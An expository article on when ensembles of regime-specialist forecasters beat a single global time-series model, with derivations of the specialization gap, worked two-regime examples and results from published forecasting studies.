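# When ensembles of regime-specialist forecasters beat a single global model, and what drives the gap

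## Global models, specialists and regimes

A global model is a single forecasting rule fitted to every series and every period in the data set. The alternative is to divide the data into regimes, which are states or types with their own relation between past and future values, fit a specialist model to each, and then choose among the specialists' forecasts or combine them. Neither approach is more accurate in every case. Economists adopted specialists to deal with recessions, and statisticians used them for rivers and animal populations whose cycles no linear equation reproduced. Machine-learning researchers adopted them later to keep the subtasks of a neural network from interfering with one another.

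### The forecasting task

A time series, such as an hourly record of a city's electricity demand, is a sequence of observations in which order matters because each value depends on earlier ones. A forecasting model takes the most recent stretch of observations, called the input window, and estimates values for a number of steps ahead, called the forecast horizon. With hourly data, a model with a window of 168 and a horizon of 24 uses the past week to forecast the next day. Sliding the window along the record one hour at a time produces training pairs, each matching a week with the day that followed it. A year of readings yields 8,569 pairs, but neighbouring pairs overlap almost completely, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

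The usual penalty for a wrong forecast is the squared error, the difference between forecast and outcome multiplied by itself. A miss of four gigawatts therefore counts sixteen times as much as a miss of one. Under this penalty, the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, given what the forecaster knows. When those outcomes form two separate clusters, the mean can lie between them, where no outcomes fall.

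A model's errors on the data used to fit it are a poor guide to its errors on new data, since a flexible enough model can reproduce random quirks of its training data. A standard textbook treatment, *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, therefore splits the data into a training part, which sets the model's parameters, and a test part, which measures its accuracy. This out-of-sample testing matters more than usual for ensembles of specialists, because every added specialist brings parameters that improve the fit to past data whether or not they improve forecasts. Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, described it as a puzzle that models with several regimes had fitted economic data better than linear ones without forecasting better.

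### One rule or several

Electricity demand on working days and holidays is a useful running example. Demand usually drops on holidays because people work less and factories slow down. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) notes that areas with many tourists may use more electricity on holidays, and that the Christmas dip is hard to see in France, where much of the load is electric heating. Most holidays come only once a year, so a forecaster has few examples of each.

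A global model for this case is one function, fitted to all days, that forecasts any day from the week before it. The specialist approach fits one function to working days and another to holidays, and uses the calendar to choose between them. The rule that selects or weights the specialists is called the gate.

Suppose now that the utility has to forecast a thousand substations as well as one city. It could fit a separate function to each substation's record, which is a local model, or fit a single function to all the records pooled together, which is a global model. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) define the two this way in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, and treat them as ends of a scale that depends on how finely the set of series is divided. Specialists for groups of series lie in between.

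A global model in this sense uses the same parameters for every substation, but it does not use one substation's demand to predict another's. Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025) explain in *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, a study of Alberta's power grid, that the forecast for each series can still be based only on that series' own past.

### Two kinds of regime

The word "regime" covers two situations that require different evidence. In the first, a single series moves between states over time, as an economy does between expansion and contraction, or a city between working days and holidays. The forecaster has to tell which state holds now and which will hold over the forecast horizon, and yesterday's answer may be wrong today. In the second, a collection contains lasting types of series. A shop beside an office block and a shop beside a beach have different customers,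 so the same sales over the past week imply different sales for the weekend. Because the type doesn't change, a forecaster who has watched a shop for a year can identify its type once and reuse that answer.

Econometrics and finance have mostly studied states, such as calm and turbulent markets. *Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026), for example, compares models that forecast volatility, the size of price swings in a market, on six assets. In calm periods, a recurrent neural network forecast best on all six. In turbulent periods, the strongest single models were two from the older GARCH family, statistical equations in which large recent swings raise the forecast of the next ones.

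Research on large collections of series, such as those for retail products or electricity meters, has mostly studied regimes that are types of series. These studies usually compare one model for all series, one model per series, and one model per cluster of similar series. Neural-network researchers work on both kinds of regime, sometimes within a single system.

Real data can contain both differences between measuring points and changes within one point's record. Ahmadi and colleagues distinguish the two and give the example of customers who install solar panels or buy electric vehicles. Such a household has changed type, and a forecaster who classified it by its old type will keep using the wrong specialist until someone notices.

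### Threshold, Markov-switching and mixture-of-experts models

In a threshold model the regime depends on whether some variable has crossed a set level. Tong (2010), in *Threshold Models in Time Series Analysis*, a review by the statistician who introduced the approach, gives as its best-known form

$$X_t = \begin{cases} \alpha + \beta X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t & \text{if } X_{t-d} \le r \\ \gamma + \delta X_{t-1} + \phi\,\varepsilon_t & \text{if } X_{t-d} > r \end{cases}$$

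where $r$ is the threshold, $d$ a delay and $\varepsilon_t$ random noise. Here the series' own past value picks the equation. An outside variable can do the same job: in Tong's example of an Icelandic river, the flow responds differently to temperature once the glaciers in its catchment begin to melt. In both cases the regime is visible to anyone who knows the threshold and has measured the variable.

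In the Markov-switching model, by contrast, the regime is hidden. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, assumed that the economist has to infer the regime's probability from the behaviour of the series. The regime follows a Markov chain, so the probability of each regime next quarter depends only on the regime this quarter. Hamilton applied the method to post-war US output and found a recurring shift between positive and negative growth that could serve as a definition of recession. Tong notes that the general threshold framework had allowed for a hidden chain since 1980; Hamilton brought the model to econometricians. A forecast from such a model is an average of the forecasts for each regime, weighted by the regimes' predicted probabilities.

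A single neural network that must do different subtasks on different occasions learns slowly, because adjusting it for one subtask disturbs the others. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) addresses this problem with several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that assigns each expert a probability for each case. The system learns how to divide the task during training, whereas an earlier system of this kind needed the division in advance. The mixture of experts therefore assumes nothing about what the regimes are or how they follow one another, but it does assume that the gate can recognise the right expert from its input, which is typically the same input that the experts receive.

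These assumptions can be hard to check against data. In a second essay, also titled *Threshold models in time series analysis* (2013), Tong describes two artificial series. Both begin as noise around zero with a standard deviation of one. The first jumps to around ten whenever its previous value was 3 or more, and the second jumps to around ten at a fixed date and stays there. Noise of this size reaches 3 about once in 740 steps, and a series at ten practically never falls back below 3, so the first series also jumps once and stays. Given a single record, almost nobody could tell whether a threshold rule or a one-time break produced it.

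### Averaging similar models, and choosing among different ones

An ensemble is any forecaster that combines several models. Most ensembles average models that all do the same job. Montero-Manso and Hyndman describe the combination of simple models as the most widespread approach to automatic forecasting for four decades. Averaging works because the models' errors partly cancel, and it doesn't require knowing which model is currently better. If two unbiased forecasts have equally large and unrelated errors, their average has half the expected squared error of either.

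The holiday model forecasts working days badly, and a plain average of it and the working-day model would be too low on working days and too high on holidays. The value of specialists therefore depends on a gate, which can use a single specialist for each forecast (hard selection) or average several, weighted by how probable each regime is (soft weighting). The survey *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis* (Sun, Kudrat and colleagues, 2026) counts both arrangements as mixtures of experts, along with "ungated" systems that fuse all their experts' outputs without routing. So a paper can report a gain for a "mixture of experts" that has no gate.

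### Why a fair test needs matched controls

Several specialists with a gate usually have more parameters than the global model they compete with. They may also have more information, and if the gate blends their forecasts, they also benefit from averaging. Any of these advantages could lower the error even if specialization contributes nothing. A matched control is a comparison model with the same parameter budget, or the same number of members, but no informative specialization.

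In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues compared mixtures of four and eight experts with ordinary networks of roughly equal parameter count on recognising four vowels from recordings of 75 speakers. All four systems classified 90% of the test cases correctly, but the mixtures needed about half as many passes through the training data. On this task, specialization sped up training without improving accuracy. They attributed the identical scores to the data set, in which small changes to the decision boundaries did not change which cases were misclassified.

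Khoury, Omari and Schuster (2026) show in *Learning What to Share* how much a missing control can mislead in forecasting. They added small trainable corrections to neural forecasters that had already been trained and frozen. On one of these forecasters, PatchTST, four expert corrections with a learned mixture for each series cut the mean squared error by 12.4%, averaged over eleven data sets and two horizons. A single correction shared by all series, with the same parameter budget, cut it by 5.8%, and experts assigned to series at random cut it by 6.3%. Close to half of the apparent gain from specialization was therefore available without specialization. On another forecaster, iTransformer, the shared correction cut the error by only 0.6%, against 7.6% for the learned mixtures, so a standard discount can't replace the control.

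Models with the same number of parameters can still differ in the information they receive. The learned mixtures in that experiment, unlike the shared correction, used the identity of each series. Similarly, in the electricity case, if the ensemble uses the calendar to choose between the holiday and working-day specialists while the global model receives only last week's demand, the test may show only that calendars are useful. A fairer comparison would give the global model an extra input that marks holidays.

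### What decides the outcome

Five quantities determine whether several specialists have a lower out-of-sample error than one global model in a fair comparison, and how large the difference is.

Conflict between regimes is one reason specialists can beat a global model. The week before Good Friday looks much like any other week, but Good Friday itself does not look like other Fridays. The input windows are nearly identical and the expected futures differ, yet a rule that uses only the window must give both the same forecast. Khoury and colleagues measure the resulting loss of accuracy as the specialization gap, which is the expected error of the best shared rule minus that of the best regime-specific rules, given the same window. If the same window led to the same expected future on holidays and working days, specialists would have no advantage.

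The second quantity is the information the model has about the regime, because conflict between regimes harms a global model only to the extent that it cannot distinguish them. Adding a holiday marker removes much of the difficulty, and a longer input window sometimes does too, if earlier data contain signs of the regime.

Each specialist has less data to learn from than the global model, which can offset these possible gains. With ten public holidays a year, five years of records contain about 1,250 working days and 50 holidays. A holiday specialist fitted only to those 50 days has to learn from them how demand rises in the morning and responds to cold, whereas the global model learns this from all the records.

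The next factor is how accurately the gate identifies the regime. A gate based on the calendar is rarely wrong, but one that has to detect a recession from the latest output figures often is, and each mistake assigns the forecast to a model fitted to other conditions.

The last factor is the number of specialists. "Holiday" may be too coarse a regime, because Easter Monday always follows a Sunday, whereas Labour Day on 1 May moves through the week, and its effect on demand varies. Giving Labour Day its own specialist would reduce the conflict inside the holiday group, but the new specialist would have only five days to train on.

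## What one rule loses when similar inputs have different futures

Elementary probability is enough to calculate exactly how much extra error comes from issuing one forecast where two regimes call for different ones. It also shows that splitting the forecaster into specialists doesn't by itself remove that error.

### The best shared forecast and its cost

Write $x$ for the input window, $y$ for the outcome, and $m_k(x)$ for the mean outcome after window $x$ when regime $k$ holds. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability of regime $k$ given that window. Since the mean minimises squared error, the best shared forecast is the average of the regime forecasts, weighted by these probabilities:

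$$m(x) = \sum_k p_k(x)\, m_k(x)$$

Suppose after a certain kind of week, the next day's demand averages 50 gigawatts if it is a working day and 40 if it is a holiday, and 4% of such days are holidays. The best shared forecast is then 49.6 gigawatts. On average it is 0.4 too low on working days and 9.6 too high on holidays. Squaring these misses and weighting them by frequency gives $0.96 \times 0.16 + 0.04 \times 92.16 = 3.84$. This error adds to the random variation around each regime's mean, which specialists cannot remove either.

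The same split holds in general. If $k$ in the first term on the right is the regime that actually holds,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-m(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-m_k(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k(x)\,\big(m_k(x)-m(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term on the right is the error of perfectly fitted specialists when the forecaster knows the regime. The second, the specialization gap, is the variance of the regime forecasts at a given window, averaged over all windows. No cross term appears because, within a regime, deviations of outcomes from $m_k(x)$ average zero. The value of any extra information, here the regime, equals the expected squared difference between the best forecasts with and without it. The formula is a case of this standard identity, which Lee (2026) sets out in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*.

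With two regimes, the gap at a given window is $p(1-p)(m_1-m_2)^2$. Doubling the distance between the regime forecasts quadruples the gap. For a fixed distance, the gap is largest when the regimes are equally likely, so if half of the days in the example were holidays, it would be 25 instead of 3.84. A rare regime therefore adds little to the average error, but most of the error it adds falls on its own days. In the example, holidays account for 96% of the gap.

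### Differences that cost nothing

Regimes can differ greatly without creating a gap between a single model and the specialists. January demand is very different from July demand, but a week of readings is usually enough to identify the season. For almost every window, one of the probabilities $p_k(x)$ is therefore close to one, and the variance in the formula is close to zero. A single function can respond one way to winter windows and another way to summer windows. A gap requires windows that leave the regime uncertain and for which the regime forecasts differ.

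Noise doesn't create a gap either. Extra random variation in the outcomes raises the error of the shared rule and the specialists by the same amount, so the gap stays the same in absolute terms and shrinks as a percentage. This holds even when some regimes are noisier than others, as long as their means are the same. If calm and turbulent markets have the same expected return, knowing which one holds doesn't lower the squared error of a return forecast. It can help forecast volatility, because the size of the swings differs between the two markets.

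### A series with two opposite regimes

Take a series in which each value is a multiple of the previous one plus noise:

$$y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The noise is normal with mean zero and variance 1. In one regime $a = 0.8$, so high values tend to follow high values. In the other $a = -0.8$, so values tend to alternate in sign. Each regime holds half of the time, in very long stretches. A forecaster who knows the regime multiplies the last value by 0.8 or −0.8. The only remaining error is the noise, so the expected squared error is 1.

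In both regimes the variance $v$ of the series satisfies $v = 0.64v + 1$, so $v = 2.78$. The values have the same distribution in the two regimes, so a single value gives no information about which regime holds, and each still has a probability of one half. The best shared forecast from the last value alone is therefore the average of $0.8\,y_{t-1}$ and $-0.8\,y_{t-1}$. This is always zero, so the shared rule does no better than ignoring the data. Its error is the whole variance of the series, 2.78, compared with 1 for a specialist in its own regime, so the gap is 1.78.

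The gap varies from window to window. After a value of 0, both specialists forecast 0, so sharing one forecast adds no error. After a value of 3, they forecast 2.4 and −2.4, and the shared forecast of 0 adds 5.76 to the expected squared error.

When one regime is more common than the other, the shared rule with the lowest average error can do worse in the rare regime than a constant forecast. If $a = 0.8$ holds 90% of the time, the best shared rule forecasts $0.64\,y_{t-1}$ and its average error drops to 1.64. That average combines an error of 1.07 in the common regime with one of 6.76 in the rare regime, where a constant forecast of zero would have an error of only 2.78.

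These figures hold for rules that use only one past value. Earlier values give information about the sign of $a$, so a longer window shrinks the gap.

### Why specialists need more than the same window

If both specialists fit perfectly and the gate computes the correct probability of each regime from the window, soft weighting produces $\sum_k p_k(x)\,m_k(x)$. This equals $m(x)$, so the ensemble makes the same forecast as the ideal global model. In the example, a gate that uses only the last value gives each specialist a weight of one half, and the combined forecast is again zero.

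A better gate cannot remove this limit. Any system of specialists and gates that uses only $x$ is still a rule for turning $x$ into a forecast, and $m(x)$ has the lowest expected squared error of all such rules. Hard selection generally does worse than soft weighting here because it picks one regime when the window doesn't show which regime applies.

Fitted models are never ideal, however. Lee extends the identity to fitted forecasts, and the extended version shows where a real advantage can come from. Let $g$ be the forecast of the fitted global model and $s$ that of the fitted ensemble. Let $m$ be the best possible forecast from the global model's information, and $m^{+}$ the best possible from the ensemble's, which includes everything the global model has. Then

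$$\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(y-s)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(m^{+}-m)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(m-g)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(m^{+}-s)^2]$$

The left side is the ensemble's advantage. The first term on the right is the value of its extra information, such as a calendar or the identity of each series. If the two systems have the same information, this term is zero.

A variable can improve a forecast through the gate alone. In Lee's example, the outcome is a weight $w$ plus noise, and $w$ depends on yesterday's value of another variable. One specialist always forecasts 1 and the other always forecasts 0. Neither uses the other variable, but a gate that gives the first specialist the weight $w$ makes their combined forecast ideal. An analyst who checked only the specialists' equations would wrongly conclude that the variable had no predictive value. Using stock portfolio returns, Lee measured the effect of removing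 a variable from the specialists alone, then of removing it from the gate as well. The two effects had opposite signs in 42 of 240 comparisons, though Lee could not statistically distinguish any of the effects from zero.

The term $\mathbb{E}[(m-g)^2]$ is the global model's own fitting error, which can arise because the model is too limited to represent $m(x)$. Suppose the multiplier is 0.8 after a negative value and −0.8 after a positive one. The last value then determines the regime, so the specialization gap is zero and the single function $-0.8\,|y_{t-1}|$ gives the ideal forecast. Two straight-line specialists with a threshold gate can represent that function but a single straight-line global model cannot, so the specialists win without any conflict between regimes. Khoury and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for why a linear forecaster gained from a window-based gate on real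 data.

A global model with the right form can also be badly estimated. Splitting the task may make it easier to learn, as it did in the 1991 vowel experiment. Averaging several fitted models reduces estimation error too, with or without regimes.

The last term, the ensemble's fitting error, includes mistakes by the gate. This error reduces the gain from the ensemble's informational advantage and can cancel it. In some of Lee's simulations, an extra variable would have helped an ideal forecaster but made the fitted regime-switching model less accurate.

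### When the forecast is a whole distribution

Many users want the probabilities of different outcomes as well as the mean. A common penalty for such forecasts is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Under this penalty the gap between the best shared forecast and the best regime-specific forecasts is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x,k)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x)\big)\Big] = I(y;k\mid x)$$

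The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the regime's own distribution is from the shared one. Its average equals the conditional mutual information $I$, which is how much knowing the regime reduces uncertainty about the outcome once the window is known. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) derives this equality for a hidden model parameter, and *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026) states it for the loss from replacing a full description of a case with a coarser one.

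When the forecast is a full distribution, regimes with equal means can need different forecasts. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 in a calm market and 3 in a turbulent one, a shared distribution is too wide for the calm market and too narrow for the turbulent one. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) gives the general rule that more information improves the ideal forecast unless the forecast quantity is the same without it. Knowing the regime can therefore improve a forecast of the distribution without improving a forecast of the mean.

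Under log loss, the gap is also at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when two regimes are equally likely, because a shared forecast can always place half of its probability on each regime's outcomes. In the two-regime series, the log-loss gap is already about 0.67 after a value of 3. After a value of 6 it is still only 0.69, while the squared-error gap quadruples from 5.76 to 23. Much of the squared-error gap arises because the shared model must forecast a single number, which falls between the two clusters of outcomes.

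Weighting the specialists' distributions by $p_k(x)$ yields exactly the best shared distribution, so the specialists and the ideal global model are still equivalent. But a global model that always outputs a single bell curve cannot reproduce two separate clusters, so specialists are more likely to gain from the global model's limited form here than when forecasting the mean. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) splits expected log loss into the uncertainty that remains given the available information and the distance between the forecast distribution and the true one. Better modelling reduces only the distance, so reducing the remaining uncertainty requires more information.

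### GalaxyTS, an artificial data set with a known gap

Nobody can calculate the gap exactly on real data, because the functions $m_k(x)$ are unknown. Khoury and colleagues therefore built GalaxyTS, a synthetic dataset for which they can calculate it. It contains 512 series of 12,000 steps each. Every series is a weighted sum of four components, and each component repeats a damped copy of its own past after a fixed delay, with fresh noise added. The delays are 108, 122, 136 and 150 steps. The weights differ from series to series, so the past values that matter most for the future differ too.

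The input window is 96 steps, shorter than every delay, so all the series have identical statistical properties within it and nothing in the window reveals which type of series produced it. This is a larger version of the two-regime example, except that each series keeps its type instead of switching between states. The best shared rule is the plain average of the 512 series-specific rules, and the specialization gap is the spread of those rules around their average.

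Raising the separation setting, which runs from 0 to 1, makes the types more distinct but also strengthens the echoes of the past, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Each series has a variance of 1. At horizon 96, raising the setting from 0 to 1 lowers the error of the exact shared rule from 0.926 to 0.830 and that of the exact series-specific rules from 0.900 to 0.713. On the test windows, the gap between the two errors grows from 2.8% to 14.2% of the shared error. At horizon 720 it grows only from 0.7% to 9.6%, because most of those steps lie beyond the reach of a single echo, where even the correct rule can predict little.

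Khoury and colleagues then tested how much of this possible improvement fitted models could achieve. As in their work on real data, they used four expert corrections and a matched shared correction. The table gives the reduction in error relative to the shared correction, as a percentage of the exact gap, averaged over three forecasters. Each series uses two of the four experts.

| How the experts are allocated | Horizon 96, separation 0 | Horizon 96, separation 1 | Horizon 720, separation 0 | Horizon 720, separation 1 |
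|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | −1.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| By a gate that uses the current window | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| By similarity of estimated forecasting rules | 55.1 | 47.9 | 50.5 | 42.5 |
| By a learned mixture for each series | 70.8 | 79.2 | 58.0 | 64.0 |

The window-based gate did no better than random allocation, as the theory predicts for windows that contain no sign of the type. The successful methods used the identity of each series, which the shared correction did not have. Giving the learned mixtures the window as well did not consistently help. With full separation, a variant that calculates the mixture weights exactly, instead of learning them by gradient descent, gained 82.4% over its own shared control at horizon 96 and 65.9% at horizon 720. Shuffling its fitted weights among the series raised test error in every trial, so the match between series and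 experts mattered.

The percentages are measured from the fitted shared correction, not the exact shared rule, so they don't measure the distance to a perfect forecast. They also don't show that a mixture of experts is better than a global model that receives each series' identity. GalaxyTS shows the value of knowing the type, and it was designed so that the window would hide the type. When the researchers lengthened the window to 720 steps, the error of a shared correction at full separation and horizon 96 fell to about 0.44, far below the error of even exact series-specific rules with the short window.

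How the series are grouped also matters. Grouping them by origin helps only to the extent that origin indicates how a series' past predicts its future. The generator assigns each series to one of four families, but at separation 0, series from different families often follow similar rules. In that case, one exact rule per family closes only 9.4% of the gap at horizon 96, while one per group of series with similar estimated rules closes 70.4%. At full separation, the two figures are 77.4% and 79.4%.

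### Similar histories in real data

Conflicting futures also appear in real datasets. *Aurora* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) plots four pairs of series whose recent histories look alike but whose continuations differ. Two pairs cross subject areas: a monthly tourism series with a monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, and a yearly M4 series with a financial one. The other two pairs each stay within one area, with two series from the CIF 2016 competition and two Bitcoin series, so subject area alone would not be enough to separate the regimes. The pairs are selected examples, and each shows only one realised future per series. Realised futures can differ through noise even when the expected futures agree, so the plots show that the pattern occurs but not how far apart the expected futures are.

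Aurora is a pretrained forecaster that receives a series' values, text about the series, and an image drawn from the values. On each of nine data sets with accompanying text, adding either the text or the image alone to a values-only version reduced the mean squared error, and the image reduced it more than the text did on seven of them. The image is computed from the input window, so it adds no information and must help by making the window easier for the network to use. A gain from an added input therefore does not prove that the input identified the regime.

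*Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2023) counts such cases instead of relying on chosen examples. It checks every pair of series at the same moment for histories with a cosine similarity above 0.9 and futures with a similarity below 0.5. (Cosine similarity equals 1 when one sequence of values is a positive multiple of the other.) Such pairs were rare in data on electricity, exchange rates, weather and power transformers, but much more common in four collections of road-traffic sensor data. This count also fails to separate noise from conflict, and it misses changes of state within a single series because it only compares different series. Still, the results suggest that whether specialists look useful depends partly on the benchmark. Khoury and colleagues got their largest real-data gains on traffic-sensor data with two of their three forecasters.

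One remedy is to keep the global model and give it information that the input window lacks. *Spatial-Temporal Identity* (2022) attaches a learned label to each series and to the time of day and day of the week, and reports that a simple network with these labels outperforms elaborate models of the road network. Many traffic models forecast the next hour from the past hour alone, but the same hour-long pattern can occur at different points in the daily or weekly cycle and continue differently. *MP3* (2026) calls these look-alikes "temporal mirages" and uses a longer history to tell them apart.

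Windows of past data that look alike but have different futures can sometimes be told apart without new data. One way to forecast is to search the past for episodes that resemble the present and use what followed them. *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?* (Choi, Park and Cho, 2026) compares two ways of choosing those episodes. The standard method picks the past windows that correlate most strongly with the current one. The paper's method learns from training examples which features of a window go with similar futures, but uses only past values when forecasting. It reduced the mean squared distance between the chosen episodes' futures and the actual future by 26.7% on average, and did better than the standard method in 23 of 24 tests. Correlation ignores a window's level and scale, so windows that it ranks as nearly identical may differ in ways that matter for the forecast.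 However, when the researchers blended the retrieved futures into the forecasts of five trained models, the mean squared error fell by only 1.41% on average, probably because the models had already extracted most of that information from the window.

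## What a single global model can recover

A single global model can narrow the specialization gap if it has a longer input window or an added input that identifies the series or the time.

### One function in place of a thousand

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that one shared function can produce the same forecasts as a separate local model for each series, if the models take the whole recorded history as input. Suppose a utility fits a local model to each of its thousand substations. If no two records are identical, one function can map every record to its local model's forecast, because a function can assign any output to each distinct input. If two records are identical, a deterministic fitting method yields the same local model for both, so their forecasts are the same. The proof doesn't assume that the series are similar.

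This result requires each forecast to depend on the series' own past. If a shop predicts sales of ice cream and of umbrellas from temperature alone, the two products need different forecasts at the same temperature, and no single function of temperature can give both. Adding each product's past sales as an input makes the result hold again.

The equivalence between global and local models can fail when the global model's window is short. A local model that takes only the past week as input still draws on the series' whole record, because its parameters were fitted to all of it. Two substations with the same demand last week but different earlier records can therefore get different local forecasts, while a global model with a one-week window must give them the same one. To be sure of matching the local models, the global model needs a longer window. GalaxyTS had a gap because each series'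 type could be identified from the full record but not from the 96-step window.

The proof shows only that a suitable function exists. Whether a forecaster can find it from limited data is a separate question.

### How the comparison changes as the collection grows

For that question, Montero-Manso and Hyndman use a standard bound on overfitting. Let $K$ be the number of series and $N$ the effective number of independent observations in each, and scale the errors to lie between 0 and 1. If the fitting method chooses among $C$ candidate functions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

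$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log C + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the fitted data and $E_{\text{out}}$ the expected error on new data. A global method with a million candidates has $C = 10^6$, however many series there are. A local method that chooses among 1,000 candidates for each series has $C = 1000^K$, because every combination of choices counts.

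With $N = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, increasing the collection from one series to a thousand reduces the square-root term from 0.23 to 0.19 for the local method and from 0.30 to 0.009 for the global one. Local models gain little from a larger collection because each new series adds another local function to estimate along with its data.

The global method can use this advantage to fit a more flexible function or a longer window. If complexity is measured by the number of past values used, a thousand local models that use three values each are as complex as one global model that uses 3,000. Dividing the collection into a few groups and fitting one model to each gives a complexity between the local and global extremes.

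The bound assumes that the series are independent, and it describes the worst case. A better bound does not guarantee a lower error, and the global model may fit the existing data worse. For one series alone, with the same candidate functions, the local model has the better bound.

### Large collections of real series

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested these ideas with deliberately simple global models. They fitted one linear equation by least squares to 617 monthly series from the M1 forecasting competition and gradually lengthened its window of past values. With 25 past values and 25 parameters, it beat all the standard local methods. These included automatically selected ARIMA models, which are linear equations in past values and past errors and needed about 1,600 parameters in total. The global model's accuracy improved by almost 30% when the window grew from 12 months to 13.

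The pattern held on most of their data sets, but not all. Longer windows made forecasts worse for weekly profits on retail products and for sales of car parts. On the monthly series of the M3 competition, the linear model remained much less accurate than the local methods, and a small neural network came close to their accuracy but didn't match it.

The local models usually fitted past data better than the global ones but lost that advantage on new data, so their weakness was overfitting rather than an inability to represent the series.

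The most direct comparison with specialists used all 100,000 series of the M4 competition, whose frequencies range from hourly to yearly. Each global model received the last 12 values and forecast the next one. The errors below are mean absolute scaled errors (MASE), the forecast's average absolute error divided by that of a rule that repeats past values, measured on the training data.

| Method | MASE |
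|---|---:|
| One linear model | 0.928 |
| One linear model per sampling frequency | 0.856 |
| One neural network | 0.815 |
| One neural network per sampling frequency | 0.763 |
| One neural network with frequency and other features as inputs | 0.760 |
| Local ARIMA models, the best local method | 0.762 |

Specialists for each frequency beat the plain global model by a clear margin. Giving the global model the frequency and some summary features of each series removed their entire advantage. The features may also carry information from beyond the 12-value window, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frequency label.

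Another of their experiments shows that grouping can improve forecasts even when the groups don't correspond to regimes. They divided the monthly M4 series into ten groups at random and fitted a linear model to each. These ten models forecast better than one linear model for all the series, and the same happened on most of the other data sets they tried. Because the groups were random, the improvement came from the extra parameters.

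### A longer window in the two-regime example

In the series whose multiplier is 0.8 in one regime and −0.8 in the other, a rule that used only the last value had an error of at least 2.78. Even a linear rule has a lower error if it also uses the value before that. Over two steps the multiplier is $0.8^2$ or $(-0.8)^2$, which is 0.64 in both regimes. The best linear rule therefore ignores $y_{t-1}$, puts a weight of 0.64 on $y_{t-2}$, and has an error of $2.78 \times (1 - 0.64^2) = 1.64$.

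Using more past values doesn't improve the linear rule. It can use only the correlations between values at different lags, and averaged over the two regimes, these are exactly the correlations of a series that follows $0.64\,y_{t-2}$ plus noise.

A nonlinear rule can infer the sign of the multiplier. Let $S$ be the sum of the products of neighbouring values in the window. These products tend to be positive when the multiplier is 0.8 and negative when it is −0.8. If one regime holds throughout the window, the odds in favour of 0.8 are $e^{1.6S}$ to 1, and the ideal forecast is

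$$m = 0.8\,\tanh(0.8\,S)\;y_{t-1}$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1, so the forecast moves smoothly from one specialist's answer to the other's. If the last two values are 1 and then 2, $S$ is 2 and the odds in favour of 0.8 are already about 25 to 1. The ideal forecast is 1.47, compared with 1.6 from the correct specialist and 0.64 from the linear rule.

| Information and rule | Expected squared error |
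|---|---:|
| Last value, any rule | at least 2.78 |
| Last two values or more, best linear rule | 1.64 |
| Last two values, ideal rule | 1.26 |
| Last ten values, ideal rule | below 1.06 |
| Last twenty values, ideal rule | below 1.01 |
| Regime known | 1 |

A single function with a window of twenty values captures nearly all of the specialists' gain, but it has to be nonlinear. The error of linear global models stops falling at 1.64, so a forecaster who tried only those might wrongly conclude that specialists were necessary.

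These figures assume that regimes last much longer than the window. If a regime lasts 1,000 steps on average, only about 2% of twenty-value windows contain a switch, but just after a switch, nearly all the products in $S$ come from the old regime. The rule then forecasts with the wrong sign, and its expected squared error is about 8, until the new products outweigh the old ones roughly ten steps later. A rule that allowed for switches would give recent products more weight and recover sooner, but it would identify the regime less reliably during stable periods. A gate that uses the same window has the same trade-off.

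### Identity as an input

When no practical window reveals the regime, the forecaster can supply that information directly. The traffic model in *Spatial-Temporal Identity* does this with learned labels for each sensor, time of day and day of the week. Each label is a list of 32 numbers, which start as random values and are trained with the rest of the network. For each forecast, the model joins the three relevant labels to an encoding of the past hour's readings and passes the result through a small ordinary network. Two sensors with the same readings over the past hour can therefore get different forecasts from the same function.

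On the PEMS04 traffic data, this model had a mean absolute error of 18.29. The best of the more elaborate models, many of which also used readings from neighbouring sensors, had an error of 18.83, and a standard recurrent network had 23.81. On a network of 883 sensors, one pass through the training data took 14 seconds, compared with 171 for Graph WaveNet, one of the stronger competing models. When one kind of label was removed at a time, accuracy fell most without the sensor labels, which suggests that lasting differences between sensors mattered more than the daily and weekly cycles.

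*Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* later examined when such labels are needed. It found that separating look-alike histories improves forecasts on data sets where such histories are common. It also notes that sensors with similar pasts and different futures are often unconnected in the road graph. That would explain why models that use neighbouring sensors' readings also do well on these data, since those readings help tell the look-alikes apart.

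Two sensors may be hard to distinguish at one moment and easy at the next, so a fixed label cannot capture the difficulty. *Addressing Spatial Indistinguishability in Spatiotemporal Prediction via Optimal Transport-Guided Masking* (2026) therefore measures it at each time step. In the hard cases, a sensor's own past may predict little about its future, but the paper argues that this future can still be inferred from other sensors' readings at the same time.

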